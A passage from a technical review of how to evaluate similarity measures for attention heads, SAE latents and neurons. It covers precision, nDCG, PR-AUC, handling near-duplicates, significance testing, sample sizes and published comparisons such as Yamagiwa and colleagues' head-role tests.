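Precision and recall do not depend on the order within the top five. nDCG falls the most because the candidate that moved down has the highest grade. Average precision would have fallen by the same amount even if that candidate's grade had been only 1.

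Two conventions also affect the scores. In *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track*, Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025) count a passage as relevant only if its grade is 2 or 3, but count a whole document as relevant if its grade is at least 1. The passage rule lowers the first list's precision to 0.40. Some programs use $2^g - 1$ instead of the grade $g$, which would raise the first list's nDCG to 0.83. The evaluator should state both choices next to the scores.

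The last two scores describe a single ranking of all pairs. As the evaluator lowers the cut-off for calling a pair related, recall rises and precision usually falls. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and average precision is a common way to calculate it. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen related pair ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated one.

| Use of the search | Score |
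|---|---|
| Picking a few components to steer | Precision at $k$ |
| Finding everything to ablate | Recall at $k$ |
| Reading down a list to collect related components | Average precision |
| Finding close matches before loose ones | nDCG |
| Merging every pair above one cut-off | PR-AUC |
| Checking whether a measure carries any signal at all | ROC-AUC |

The number of related candidates can limit a ranking's score. If a latent has only three, precision at 10 cannot exceed 0.30, and if it has 25, recall at 10 cannot exceed 0.40. Recall and average precision also depend on $R$, which is too low when the pool misses related candidates. As a rule of thumb, Craswell and colleagues trust a query's judgments only if at most 40% of the judged passages are relevant. If assessors call 15 of a latent's 26 pooled candidates related, there are probably more outside the pool. The 40% threshold may not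 apply here, because the TREC queries had far more judgments each.

If a query has no related candidates, average precision and nDCG are undefined because both divide by zero. TREC drops such queries. In component search, it is better to report how many there are and to keep them when calculating precision, since a tool would still show the user ten wrong answers.

### When related pairs are rare

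The 144 heads of GPT-2 Small form 10,296 pairs. Yamagiwa and colleagues label six of the heads as induction heads, so only 15 pairs, or 0.15%, consist of two induction heads. A random ranking of the pairs would have a ROC-AUC of about 0.5 but a PR-AUC of about 0.0015.

Suppose 5 of the 15 related pairs and 2% of the 10,281 unrelated ones pass a strict cut-off. Precision is then 2.4%, since only 5 of the roughly 211 pairs that pass are related. If 12 of the related pairs and 30% of the unrelated ones pass a looser cut-off, precision falls to 0.4%. The area under a ROC curve drawn with straight lines through these two points is still 0.79. ROC-AUC is high despite the low precision because it measures errors as a share of the unrelated pairs, and 1% of those is already about seven times the number of related pairs.

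Real scores show the same gap. When Yamagiwa and colleagues used the Projection Kernel to compare the heads' output weights, the ROC-AUC for the induction pairs was 0.842 and the PR-AUC was 0.024. They emphasise PR-AUC because of this gap. A PR-AUC of 0.024 is about 16 times chance level, but someone who merged heads based on this ranking would still be wrong nearly every time.

A user who starts from one induction head has a much easier task, because 5 of the other 143 heads (3.5%) are related to it. Scores for one ranking of all pairs are therefore not comparable with scores averaged over separate queries. PR-AUC values for groups of different sizes are not comparable either. For example, the two negative name movers form a single pair, so their PR-AUC is 1 divided by that pair's rank, which would be only 0.25 if the pair ranked fourth out of 10,296.

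Both areas require a label for every pair, which is possible for heads with known roles but not for 16,384 latents. Calculating the areas only within the pool would make the problem look much easier, because related candidates are far more common there than in the whole SAE.

### Near-duplicates at the top of the list

Copies of the same component tend to get nearly the same rank. Suppose the decoder vectors of two latents in Gemma-2-2B have a cosine of 0.97. The difference between their unit vectors has length $\sqrt{2 - 2\times 0.97} \approx 0.24$. If this difference is unrelated to the query, their cosines with the query will typically differ by about $0.24/\sqrt{2304} = 0.005$. Ten such copies could fill most of the top ten results.

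Assessors grade one pair at a time, so they would give every copy the same high grade and not notice the repetition. *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection* (2021) describes an extreme case from web search, in which 40 of the 47 relevant documents for a query were near-copies of one Wikipedia article. It also cites an experiment by Bernstein and Zobel in which giving no credit for repeated content lowered the mean average precision of systems in a 2004 TREC track by 20% on average.

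Copies are correct results when a user wants to find duplicates or every component to ablate, but a second copy adds almost nothing for a user exploring a concept.

Suppose the top five contains three copies of one related latent, another related latent and an unrelated one. Precision at 5 is 0.80 if every copy counts and 0.40 if only the first does. The evaluator could instead collapse the copies into one result and move the rest of the list up, which brings two new candidates into the top five. Precision is then 0.80 if both are related and 0.40 if neither is. Collapsing better reflects what a tool could show after removing copies, but the assessors have to judge candidates below the original cut-off.

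Craswell and colleagues faced the same choice in 2022. They grouped near-identical passages, had assessors judge one passage from each group and copied its grade to the others, which turned 24,004 judgments into 386,416. They scored the systems twice, once with near-identical passages collapsed and once with the copied grades. The nDCG@10 values were very similar, precision at 10 was somewhat higher with the copied grades, and the order of the systems was mostly stable. They published the copied grades because otherwise everyone who reused the collection would have to collapse their own results in the same way.

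But copied grades can make recall meaningless. For one query, a single huge group raised the number of passages graded "highly relevant" from 4 to 42,396, so even a perfect list of 100 passages would have a recall of about 0.2%.

A reasonable rule for latents is to treat two as copies only if their decoder cosine and co-activation are both above 0.95. Using decoder cosine alone would collapse the four children in the earlier splitting example, even though they never fire together. Since this rule uses two of the measures under test, the evaluator should fix it before calculating any scores, publish the groups, and report results with and without collapsing.

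### Comparing two measures

Some queries are easy for every measure, so the evaluator compares measures within each query. If measures A and B score $s_q(A)$ and $s_q(B)$ on query $q$, the difference is $d_q = s_q(A) - s_q(B)$. Measure A's lead over B is the mean of $d_q$ over the $n$ queries. The standard error of this mean is $\sigma_d/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences.

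A bootstrap gives a confidence interval without assuming a particular distribution. A program draws fifty queries at random from the original fifty, with repeats allowed, and calculates the mean difference. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The sampling plan described earlier took two latents from each of 25 combinations of layer and firing rate. Resampling within each pair would understate the variance by half, so drawing from all fifty queries together is safer.

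Information retrieval researchers mostly use the t-test and the Wilcoxon test, according to *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (2019). The t-test compares the mean difference with its standard error. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size, ignoring sign, and compares the ranks of the positive differences with those of the negative ones.

Comparing four measures pairwise takes six tests, each of which can give a false alarm. If the measures are equally good and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level is $1 - 0.95^6 \approx 26\%$. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons*, report a 53% chance for six systems, which take 15 tests.

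They examine several corrections for this. Suppose the six p-values, in order, are 0.004, 0.009, 0.020, 0.030, 0.20 and 0.60.

- Bonferroni divides 0.05 by the number of tests and compares every p-value with the result, 0.0083. Only the smallest passes.
- Holm starts at the same threshold but relaxes it after each success, to $0.05/5$, then $0.05/4$, and so on. The first two pass, and the procedure stops at the third.
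- Benjamini–Hochberg compares the $j$-th smallest p-value with $0.05 \times j/6$. The first four pass.

Benjamini–Hochberg is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false positives among the differences it accepts, while the other two limit the chance of having any false positive.

Otero and colleagues simulated search systems from TREC data, so they knew which differences were real. They recommend the Wilcoxon test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. With 50 queries and equally good systems, its false positive rate was almost exactly the intended one. It also detected real differences more often than any other corrected test, though no test detected many of them when there were few queries. These results are for average precision, which can take many values. Precision at 10 moves in steps of 0.1, so two systems will tie on many queries, and the bootstrap interval is a useful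 check on the Wilcoxon result.

Activation and causal similarity also depend on the text run through the model, and resampling queries does not capture this. Suvorikova and colleagues resample whole documents, because tokens from the same document are not independent, and use the same resampled documents for every comparison. In component search, the evaluator would recalculate the similarities from each resample, rerank the candidates and rescore the lists. An evaluator who has stored each document's contribution to the averages does not need to run the model again. For 1,300 pooled pairs and the 36,864 passages behind latent 1661's dashboard, storing the products of activations would take about 48 million numbers.

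New rankings can include candidates that nobody has judged. In this check, the simplest solution is to rank only the pooled candidates. Decoder cosine gives the same list every time because it does not use text.

This method is least reliable for rare latents. A given document is missing from about 37% of resamples. If two latents fire together in only three documents, all three are missing from about 5% of resamples, and the pair's co-activation drops to 0 in those resamples. In a simulation by Suvorikova and colleagues, the 95% intervals contained the true values 94.5–95.5% of the time, but much less often when a few rare documents had a large effect. Those intervals were for smooth averages. A top-ten list can change abruptly when two candidates have nearly equal scores, so intervals for list scores are probably less accurate.

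Neither bootstrap shows whether the result would hold for another SAE. Suvorikova and colleagues measured a difference between two topics in five SAEs that differed only in their random seed. The standard error due to seeds was 0.0038, about twice the 0.0018 due to documents. Although they compared topics rather than measures, recommending a measure in general after testing it on one SAE would still be risky.

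A p-value also does not account for uncertainty in the grades. The evaluator should therefore score every measure with assessor A's grades alone and again with assessor B's alone, in addition to using the random mixtures of grades described earlier. If co-activation leads decoder cosine by 6 percentage points under A's grades but trails by 1 point under B's, the study has not shown which measure is better, even if the 6-point difference is statistically significant.

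### How many queries a difference needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ at the 5% level, the evaluator needs about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma_d}{\delta}\right)^2$$

queries. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. With a Bonferroni correction for six tests, it rises to about 3.48. The table assumes that $\sigma_d$ is 0.25 for precision at 10, which an evaluator should replace with an estimate from a pilot study.

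| True difference in precision at 10 | Queries for one test | Queries for six tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 49 | 76 |
| 0.05 | 196 | 303 |
| 0.02 | 1,225 | 1,892 |

Fifty queries, the usual minimum for a TREC task, are therefore just enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points between two measures. The 5-point lead in the earlier example of assessor disagreement would have a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 12 points. That lead would probably remain with a different assessor, but it could easily be due to the choice of queries.

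Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of queries needed. With 26 candidates per query, two assessors and two minutes per judgment, 196 queries would take about 340 hours. Comparing closely related measures takes fewer queries because the difference between their scores varies less from query to query. If encoder and decoder cosine share nine of their top ten candidates on every query, $\sigma_d$ is at most 0.1, and about 31 queries are enough to detect a 5-point difference. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) does the same kind of calculation, using a method by Sakai to find the number of queries needed for a chosen power.

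### Reference lines

A precision of 0.30 could be excellent or worthless, depending on how well a random ranking and a person could score. Every report should therefore include three reference lines.

The lowest baseline is a random ranking. For an induction head in GPT-2 Small, its expected precision is $5/143 = 0.035$. For latents, the evaluator can estimate random precision from the random pairs in the pool. If assessors judge 4 of the 200 random pairs related, it is about 0.02. Shuffling the pooled candidates would give a much higher figure, because the measures have already selected them. If 10 of 26 pooled candidates are related, a shuffled pool has an expected precision of 0.38.

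The next baseline is a random ranking of components from the query's own layer. Of the six induction heads, three are in layer 5, one is in layer 6 and two are in layer 7. For a query head in layer 5, two of the other 11 heads in the layer are related, so random choices from that layer have a precision of 0.18, about five times the figure for the whole model. A measure could reach this precision just by giving higher scores to heads in the same layer, and Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the Projection Kernel's average score within a layer was usually above its average over all pairs. If a measure's results come mostly from other layers, a stricter control replaces each returned head with a random head from that head's layer.

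In a search within one SAE, all the candidates come from the same layer, so this line is the same as the first. Drawing random latents with about the same firing rate as the ones the measure returned makes more sense there. That would show whether co-activation does more than match dense latents with other dense latents.

The highest line is the human ceiling described earlier, which scores one assessor's ranking against the other's grades. Many candidates share a grade, so the evaluator should break ties at random and average the score over many orders. Suppose that, under assessor A's grades, precision is 0.08 for frequency-matched random latents, 0.52 for co-activation and 0.70 for assessor B. Co-activation is then 71% of the way from chance to human performance. The comparison slightly favors assessor B, who ranked only 26 preselected candidates, while the measure selected its ten from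 16,383.

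## What published comparisons have found

Researchers have compared similarity measures for heads, latents and neurons, but each comparison covers only part of the procedure described so far. Some researchers score a measure against labels that others made for a different purpose. Others check one measure against another without using labels.

### Attention heads with known roles

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested five weight measures on GPT-2 Small, using the known roles of attention heads as labels. They started with the roles Wang and colleagues had found in the name task, swapped one duplicate-token head for another, and added more previous-token and induction heads based on their own scores. This labelled 36 of the 144 heads, in seven classes.

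Two of the measures were the Projection Kernel and the Composition Score. A third, Simple-CS, applies the Composition Score's formula directly to one weight matrix from each head. Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) is a standard way to compare two sets of vectors, and Procrustes similarity measures how well one matrix fits another after the best rotation.

The first test pairs each attention head with every head in a later layer and ranks the 9,504 pairs by how closely the earlier head's output weights match the later head's query, key or value weights. Precision is the share of heads listed so far that have a label, and recall is the share of all labelled heads that have been listed so far. The table gives the PR-AUC for each type of weight.

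| Measure | Output–query | Output–key | Output–value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection Kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |
| Simple-CS | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 |
| Composition Score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |

A quarter of the heads have a label, so a random ranking would score about 0.25. The Composition Score is hardly better than that on average, and the Projection Kernel's 0.395 is a moderate improvement. But a hit only means a head has some label. A previous-token head paired with a name mover counts as two hits even if neither affects the other. The test therefore shows which measure gives high scores to heads from the name circuit, but it doesn't show which one finds related pairs.

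The second test is closer to a similarity search. It compares weights of the same type (queries with queries, outputs with outputs, and so on) over all 10,296 pairs of heads, and a pair is correct only if both heads belong to the same class. Across classes and weight types, the Projection Kernel averaged a PR-AUC of 0.047 and a ROC-AUC of 0.809. Procrustes similarity had the second-highest average PR-AUC, at 0.038. The Composition Score averaged a PR-AUC of 0.013 and a ROC-AUC of 0.785.

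A single pair could account for the Projection Kernel's lead over the Composition Score. The average PR-AUC covers 28 rankings, from seven classes and four weight types, and the two negative name movers form a class with only one pair. If a measure ranked that pair first for one weight type, its average would rise by 1/28, or 0.036, which is more than the 0.034 gap between the two measures. The scores for each class are therefore a better guide than the average.

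Depth is another possible explanation for high scores, because heads with the same role tend to be in nearby layers. The six induction heads are all in layers 5 to 7. A ranking that ignored the weights and ordered pairs only by the distance between their layers, closest first, would have a ROC-AUC of about 0.82 for the induction pairs, almost as high as the 0.842 that the Projection Kernel reached with output weights. Its PR-AUC would be under 0.01, however, compared with 0.024 for the Projection Kernel. The weights seem to improve the top of the ranking, but depth alone could account for most of the ROC-AUC.

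### Two measures that agree except at the top

Across all pairs in the first test, rank correlations between the Projection Kernel and the Composition Score ranged from 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations were −0.25 for output–query, −0.11 for output–key and 0.19 for output–value.

Part of this drop comes from how the pairs were selected. A pair with a very high score on one measure is included even if its other score is ordinary, which weakens the correlation among the selected pairs. For two bell-shaped scores with a correlation of 0.87, the same selection would lower it to roughly 0.2. The output–value result is about what selection alone would produce, while the other two are clearly below that level. A high overall correlation is therefore poor evidence that two measures will return similar lists.

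The top-ranked pairs from the Composition Score and the Projection Kernel look different. For the 20 highest-scoring pairs of each weight type, the Composition Score's diagram contains 16 labelled heads and 30 unlabelled ones, many of them in early layers. The Projection Kernel's diagram has more links between labelled heads, such as one from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6. However, the Projection Kernel also misses known links. Wang and colleagues found that duplicate-token and induction heads feed the S-inhibition heads, but the Projection Kernel gives the corresponding output–key pairs low scores, and none of them are in the top 30.

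Head 4.7, which appears repeatedly in the Projection Kernel's diagram, is an identity head. Each token attends almost entirely to itself, so the head can pass information along without moving it between positions. Its output weights match the keys of many later heads, and the outputs of many earlier heads match its value weights, which makes it a hub like the latents that Bal found. Yamagiwa and colleagues discovered its role because of these repeated matches, so a hub can be a useful lead even when it is a poor answer to any one query.

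### The same tests on other models

Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated both tests on BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, using roles from another group's study of the name task. The Projection Kernel again had the highest average PR-AUC, but the order of the other measures changed.

| Measure | Labelled heads, BLOOM | Labelled heads, Qwen2 | Same-class pairs, BLOOM: PR / ROC | Same-class pairs, Qwen2: PR / ROC |
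|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection Kernel | 0.268 | 0.251 | 0.027 / 0.866 | 0.032 / 0.781 |
| Simple-CS | 0.224 | 0.222 | 0.015 / 0.869 | 0.004 / 0.794 |
| Composition Score | 0.141 | 0.190 | 0.003 / 0.844 | 0.005 / 0.804 |
| Linear CKA | 0.155 | 0.092 | 0.001 / 0.533 | 0.024 / 0.509 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.147 | 0.091 | 0.001 / 0.568 | 0.024 / 0.557 |

Linear CKA ranked second at detecting labelled heads in GPT-2 Small, third in BLOOM and fourth in Qwen2. An evaluator who tested only GPT-2 Small would have recommended it over Simple-CS, which did better in the other two models.

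The results also depend on the evaluation metric. By ROC-AUC, the Projection Kernel came second in BLOOM and third in Qwen2. In Qwen2, linear CKA had a ROC-AUC near chance but a PR-AUC about five times the Composition Score's. This may be because several Qwen2 heads share key and value weights. Linear CKA gives identical weights the highest possible score, so if some of those heads also share a role, a few correct pairs will be at the top of an otherwise random list.

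All these labels come from one task. They also give each head a single class, although head 10.7, a negative name mover, has a high induction score too. An unlabelled head may have a clear role in another task, but finding two such heads doesn't improve a measure's score. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that the Composition Score may capture relations that the name task doesn't involve, and suggest adding tasks with other known circuits, such as comparing years or completing a program's documentation.

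### Decoder cosine and causal links between layers

*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* uses labels from interventions to test whether decoder cosine similarity can find the latents that cause another latent to fire. Under the relevance criterion, this is a feeding relation. Two latents can have this relation without having similar triggers or similar effects, so a poor result here doesn't show that decoder cosine is poor at finding similar latents.

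The experiment used three SAEs on Pythia-160M: one on the residual stream after layer 7, one on the output of layer 8's MLP, and one on the residual stream after layer 8. Each candidate link was a triple of a state latent from the first SAE, an update latent from the second and a target latent from the third. The researchers ran 20 million tokens through the model and kept the 262,735 triples in which the target changed more than the state and the update would separately predict.

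They then removed the update latent's contribution on tokens where both the state and the update were active, and measured the target's activation before ($z_t$) and after ($\tilde z_t$):

$$A = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[\tilde z_t \mid s,u]}{\mathrm{sd}(z_t)}.$$

A triple counts as a strong link if $A$ is at least 2 in either direction. This was true of 38,125 triples (14.5%).

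Precision and recall can be computed from the published counts by treating the strong links as the relevant items. In a smaller check on Gemma-3-4B, between layers 21 and 22, the researchers tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 triples and found 12,139 strong links. Dashes mark combinations without a published count.

| Rule for predicting a strong link | Precision, Pythia | Recall, Pythia | Recall, Gemma |
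|---|---|---|---|
| Update–target cosine at least 0.7 | 70% | 6% | – |
| Update–target cosine at least 0.5 | 66% | 10% | – |
| Either cosine with the target at least 0.7 | – | 12% | 46% |
| Either cosine with the target at least 0.4 | – | 38% | 81% |

In Pythia, selecting pairs of update and target latents with a high cosine finds causal links with nearly five times the precision of random selection, but misses 94% of the strong links. The links it finds are probably the simple cases, in which the update latent writes almost exactly the direction that the target latent represents.

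The Gemma result is weaker. In Gemma, 68% of the strong links were among the 30,000 triples with the highest update–target cosine, and 14% were among the 30,000 with the highest state–target cosine. If both rankings covered the full set of triples, a random 30,000 would have included 13% of the strong links, so the state–target cosine was barely better than chance, while the update–target cosine worked well. But the tested triples came from the top of the researchers' own ranking, and 40% of them were strong, so the recall figures for the two models are not directly comparable.

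Pool bias affects the Pythia figures as well. The 262,735 triples come from a filter on activation statistics alone, so a pair of latents that failed the filter is missing even if it has a high cosine and a real causal link. The figures also count triples rather than pairs, so if one update latent drives one target alongside 50 different state latents, that pair can count 50 times.

The threshold for a strong link is easier to reach for rare latents. If the standard deviation is computed over all tokens, a target that fires with strength 1 on 0.1% of them has a standard deviation of about 0.03, and a change of only 0.06 in its activation is enough. In a separate test that ablated the state latent and measured the update latent, the median effect was 40.6 standard deviations, which would be hard to reach unless the standard deviations were very small. Some of the strong links may therefore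 reflect changes that are small relative to how strongly the target normally fires.

### Decoder similarity and similar explanations

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested whether latents with similar decoder directions also have similar explanations. They used 95,206 pairs of latents from 136 SAEs, covering seven SAE designs and several small language models. They used a language model to explain each latent from the passages where it fired most strongly, and a text-embedding model to turn the explanations into vectors. For each pair, they then compared the cosine similarity of the explanation vectors with that of the decoder directions.

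The rank correlation between decoder cosine and explanation similarity was 0.42 over all pairs of latents. It was positive in 130 of the 136 SAEs, with a median of 0.43. If both scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of this size means that, for two pairs of latents picked at random, the pair with the higher decoder cosine will have the more similar explanations about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

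The correlation also depends on which pairs are sampled. The sample averaged about 700 pairs per SAE, while an SAE with 4,096 latents has more than 8 million. Most of those have a decoder cosine near zero, so a sample with more high-cosine pairs will show a stronger correlation than a random one. Mistakes in the explanations, like those in the mismatched pair that Balcells and colleagues found, can also affect the correlation.

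### Do latents with similar directions fire together?

Another analysis by Zhang and Wang is probably more useful for judging decoder cosine because it compares the tokens on which the latents fire rather than explanations. They matched pairs of latents with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 to pairs below 0.3 whose latents fired about as often, then sorted both groups by how much the latents' tokens overlapped.

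| Overlap between the two latents' tokens | Cosine at least 0.7 | Cosine below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates: each fires on at least 80% of the other's tokens | 27% | 2% |
| Nested: one fires mostly where the other does, but not the reverse | 16% | 1% |
| Separate: at most 10% of their combined tokens in common | 22% | 80% |
| Partial overlap | 35% | 17% |

Decoder cosine clearly carries information about when latents fire, but if every pair above 0.7 were merged, only about a quarter of the merged pairs would be near-duplicates. In roughly a fifth of the pairs, the latents write similar directions on almost entirely different tokens. Suvorikova and colleagues had proved that this is possible, and these figures show that it is common in trained SAEs.

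In one SAE on Pythia-160M, a latent that fires on "they" and another that fires on "he" and "she" have decoder vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.76, but the two never fired together on a fresh sample of text. If a search for one returned the other, the result would be good for someone exploring pronouns but bad for someone looking for duplicates.

To find out how often such pairs are related in meaning, Zhang and Wang gave GPT-5.6 Sol up to eight passages for each latent, without showing it their decoder cosine. The model judged every pair twice, reversing the order of the latents the second time. It classified both latents as parts of one broader category in 13% of the high-cosine pairs with separate tokens, compared with 3% of the matched low-cosine pairs. For more than half of the pairs in each group, however, it judged the evidence insufficient at least once, so eight passages may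 be too few for many latents.

They also tested one pair of latents by steering. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "their" and "whose", and their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. On 18 prompts where neither latent was active, adding either direction raised the logit of "aim" by about 0.6 on average. Two unrelated control directions of the same length had much less effect. However, the researchers chose "aim" after an exploratory search, and two similar directions will often have similar effects on a single word. The test is good evidence that the latents can have the same effect, but weak evidence that the model normally uses them this way.

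Latents that contribute the most activation in an SAE tend to have more close neighbours. Zhang and Wang ranked latents by their average share of the total activation on a token. In the median SAE, active latents in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many neighbours with decoder cosine above 0.7 as the average active latent. Queries chosen from these latents would therefore return more close neighbours by decoder cosine than typical latents would.

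### Neighbours by direction and neighbours by description

Lin and colleagues, whose work on jailbreak defences came up earlier, compared the two kinds of neighbour list directly. They chose six latents in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found the nearest neighbours of each, once by decoder cosine and once by the similarity of the latents' explanations. They then compared the neighbours' nonlocality, a measure of how much of the preceding text affects whether a latent fires. If $p_t$ is the share of the total influence that comes from token $t$, the nonlocality is

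$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A token's influence is the squared length of the derivative of the latent's activation with respect to that token's embedding. $H$ is 0 bits if one token has all the influence and 7 bits if 128 tokens share it equally.

A latent for the name "Robert" has a nonlocality of 0.98 bits, which suggests it responds to little more than the name. The table shows its three nearest neighbours under each measure.

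| Neighbours by decoder cosine | Bits | Neighbours by explanation | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and its impact on health | 1.81 | The name "Robert" | 1.00 |
| The name "Robert" | 1.00 | Specific individuals or names | 4.76 |
| The word "once" | 1.50 | Specific individuals or names | 3.62 |

The right-hand list looks much better judging by the explanations, but two of its three latents depend on a much wider stretch of text than the query does, so they probably detect people in some other way. The latents in the left-hand list depend on about as much text as the query does, though two of them have no obvious connection with the name Robert.

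The pattern was similar for latents about quality, the timing of events, relative clauses and uncertainty. Across these four latents and the "Robert" one, the three nearest neighbours by decoder cosine differed from the query by 0.5 bits on average, compared with 1.9 bits for neighbours by explanation. The two sets of lists shared only one neighbour, the second "Robert" latent.

This comparison covers only six latents, which Lin and colleagues selected to cover the range of nonlocality. It has no random latents as a control, so it is unclear whether neighbours by explanation match the query's nonlocality better than chance. Nobody judged whether the neighbours were functionally related, and similar nonlocality is only a small part of that, since two latents can both depend on one token and have nothing else in common. The comparison does show that changing the measure can replace almost the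 entire list of neighbours.

### Neurons matched across retrained models

The search for universal neurons is an earlier version of the same problem. Gurnee and colleagues matched neurons between retrained GPT-2 models by the correlation of their activations, and used random mixtures of each layer's neurons as a baseline. If neurons were no more meaningful than arbitrary directions in their layer, the best match among real neurons would be no better than the best match among these mixtures.

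Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if it exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5, averaged over four other models, though they note that there is no principled reason for choosing 0.5. By this definition, just over 1% of neurons in GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-160M were universal, and 4.2% in GPT-2 Small.

Two results support the matches. A neuron's best match tended to be at a similar depth in the other model, although the search covered all layers. The researchers also used several hundred automated tests to identify clear triggers for many universal neurons. Some fire on one word, others right after a comma or on text about a particular region, and 18 of the 26 letters have their own neuron.

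The study also found many neurons within one model that seemed to duplicate each other. Some pairs that fire on the same word respond differently when it has a capital letter or appears inside a longer word. When the researchers compared input and output weights instead of activations, they found very few literal duplicates. A search by activation correlation would therefore return more apparent duplicates than a search by weights, and some of those neurons would respond differently to rarer inputs.

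Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) added ablations in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*. They examined five GPT-2 Small models a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training, using 5 million tokens. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% to 5.7%, and more than 80% of them were still universal at the next checkpoint. These shares are not quite comparable with the earlier 4.2%, because a neuron only had to match one other model at a time.

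Nandan and colleagues found that ablating all the universal neurons in a model changed its predictions substantially, with the largest effect coming from those in the first layer. Ablating non-universal neurons had little effect. They write that they ablated all the non-universal neurons. In GPT-2 Small, about 2,100 of the 36,864 neurons would be universal, so this would mean removing about 94% of the model's neurons, and it would be surprising if that did so little damage. They also call this group a control, so it may have been a smaller sample.

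Ablating universal neurons also did more damage when the researchers compared the two groups within each layer, so depth alone doesn't explain the result. But the researchers did not match the groups by weight size. Gurnee and colleagues had found that universal neurons usually have larger weights than other neurons in the same layer, and that alone should make ablating them do more damage.

### Why a rise in loss doesn't show that two neurons are equivalent

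Even a perfectly controlled ablation of this kind would show only that universal neurons are important, because it takes place inside one model and doesn't compare a neuron with its match in another. For example, ablating a neuron in model A might raise the loss by 0.1 because the model gets worse at predicting years, while ablating its match in model B raises the loss by the same amount because that model gets worse at closing brackets. The loss adds up all the errors, so it can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

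Ablating two equivalent neurons can also change the loss by different amounts. If model B has a backup for its neuron and model A doesn't, ablation will raise the loss much more in A, even though both neurons respond to years and promote the same tokens.

A direct test would ablate both neurons on the same text and compare how each ablation changes each logit. This is possible across retrained models because they share a vocabulary, and the causal similarity formula needs no other change. A stricter test would replace a neuron's activation with its match's activation, rescaled to the same average strength, and check whether the model's predictions stay much the same. The match would have to preserve the predictions clearly better than a random neuron from the same layer.

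Bali and colleagues matched attention heads across retrained models by their attention patterns. In an eight-layer model, the average score of the best matches fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again. They conclude that heads in the middle layers are the least stable.

Part of this may be because the heads in a layer are already similar. Bali and colleagues also compared each head with the others in its own layer, and found that heads in early and late layers resembled each other much more than heads in middle layers did. If nearly all heads in a layer have similar patterns, any of them will match any other well. Unlike the scores for universal neurons, these scores don't subtract a baseline to account for this general resemblance. A simple substitute would be to subtract a head's average similarity to all the candidates from its similarity to the best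 one.

### What the studies measured

The results above are hard to combine, because almost every study tests a different relation and uses a different score.

| Study | Relation | Labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamagiwa and colleagues | Part of one circuit; same role in it | Known roles in the name task | PR-AUC and ROC-AUC |
| *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* | One latent feeds another | Ablation of the update latent | Share of strong links above a cosine threshold |
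| Zhang and Wang | Similar explanation; same trigger | None for most pairs; a language model's reading for some | Rank correlation; overlap of tokens |
| Lin and colleagues | Similar reach into the preceding text | None | Difference in nonlocality |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Same trigger in a retrained model | None | Correlation above a random baseline |
| Nandan and colleagues | None between pairs; importance of a group | None | Loss and change in predictions |
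| Bali and colleagues | Same attention pattern in a retrained model | None | Cosine of the best match |

Only the first two studies have labels for a substantial part of their comparison, and neither set covers what most users of a similarity list want. One set gives known roles in a single task, which leaves out three quarters of the heads in GPT-2 Small. The other gives causal links between layers, which are a different relation from similarity. The remaining studies mainly show where measures agree. This can help to choose a varied pool, but not to decide which measure is right when two disagree.

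None of the seven comparisons evaluates activation, weight and causal similarity on the same queries with the same labels. Ranking the three from these results would mean combining a PR-AUC for heads, a recall figure for Pythia latents and a correlation between explanations, which are not comparable. Other work, including Song and colleagues' model ratings, Bal's matches to known concepts, and Chouman and colleagues' component search, covers further parts of the procedure but does not provide such a test.

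None of the seven papers reports agreement between several people who graded retrieved components. Dreyer and colleagues asked people to compare neurons, but using image patches, and Paulo and Belrose compared two human judges on single latents instead of pairs. The two judgments in Zhang and Wang's audit came from the same language model, so their agreement measures how consistent that model is when the order changes and can't replace a kappa between two independent assessors.
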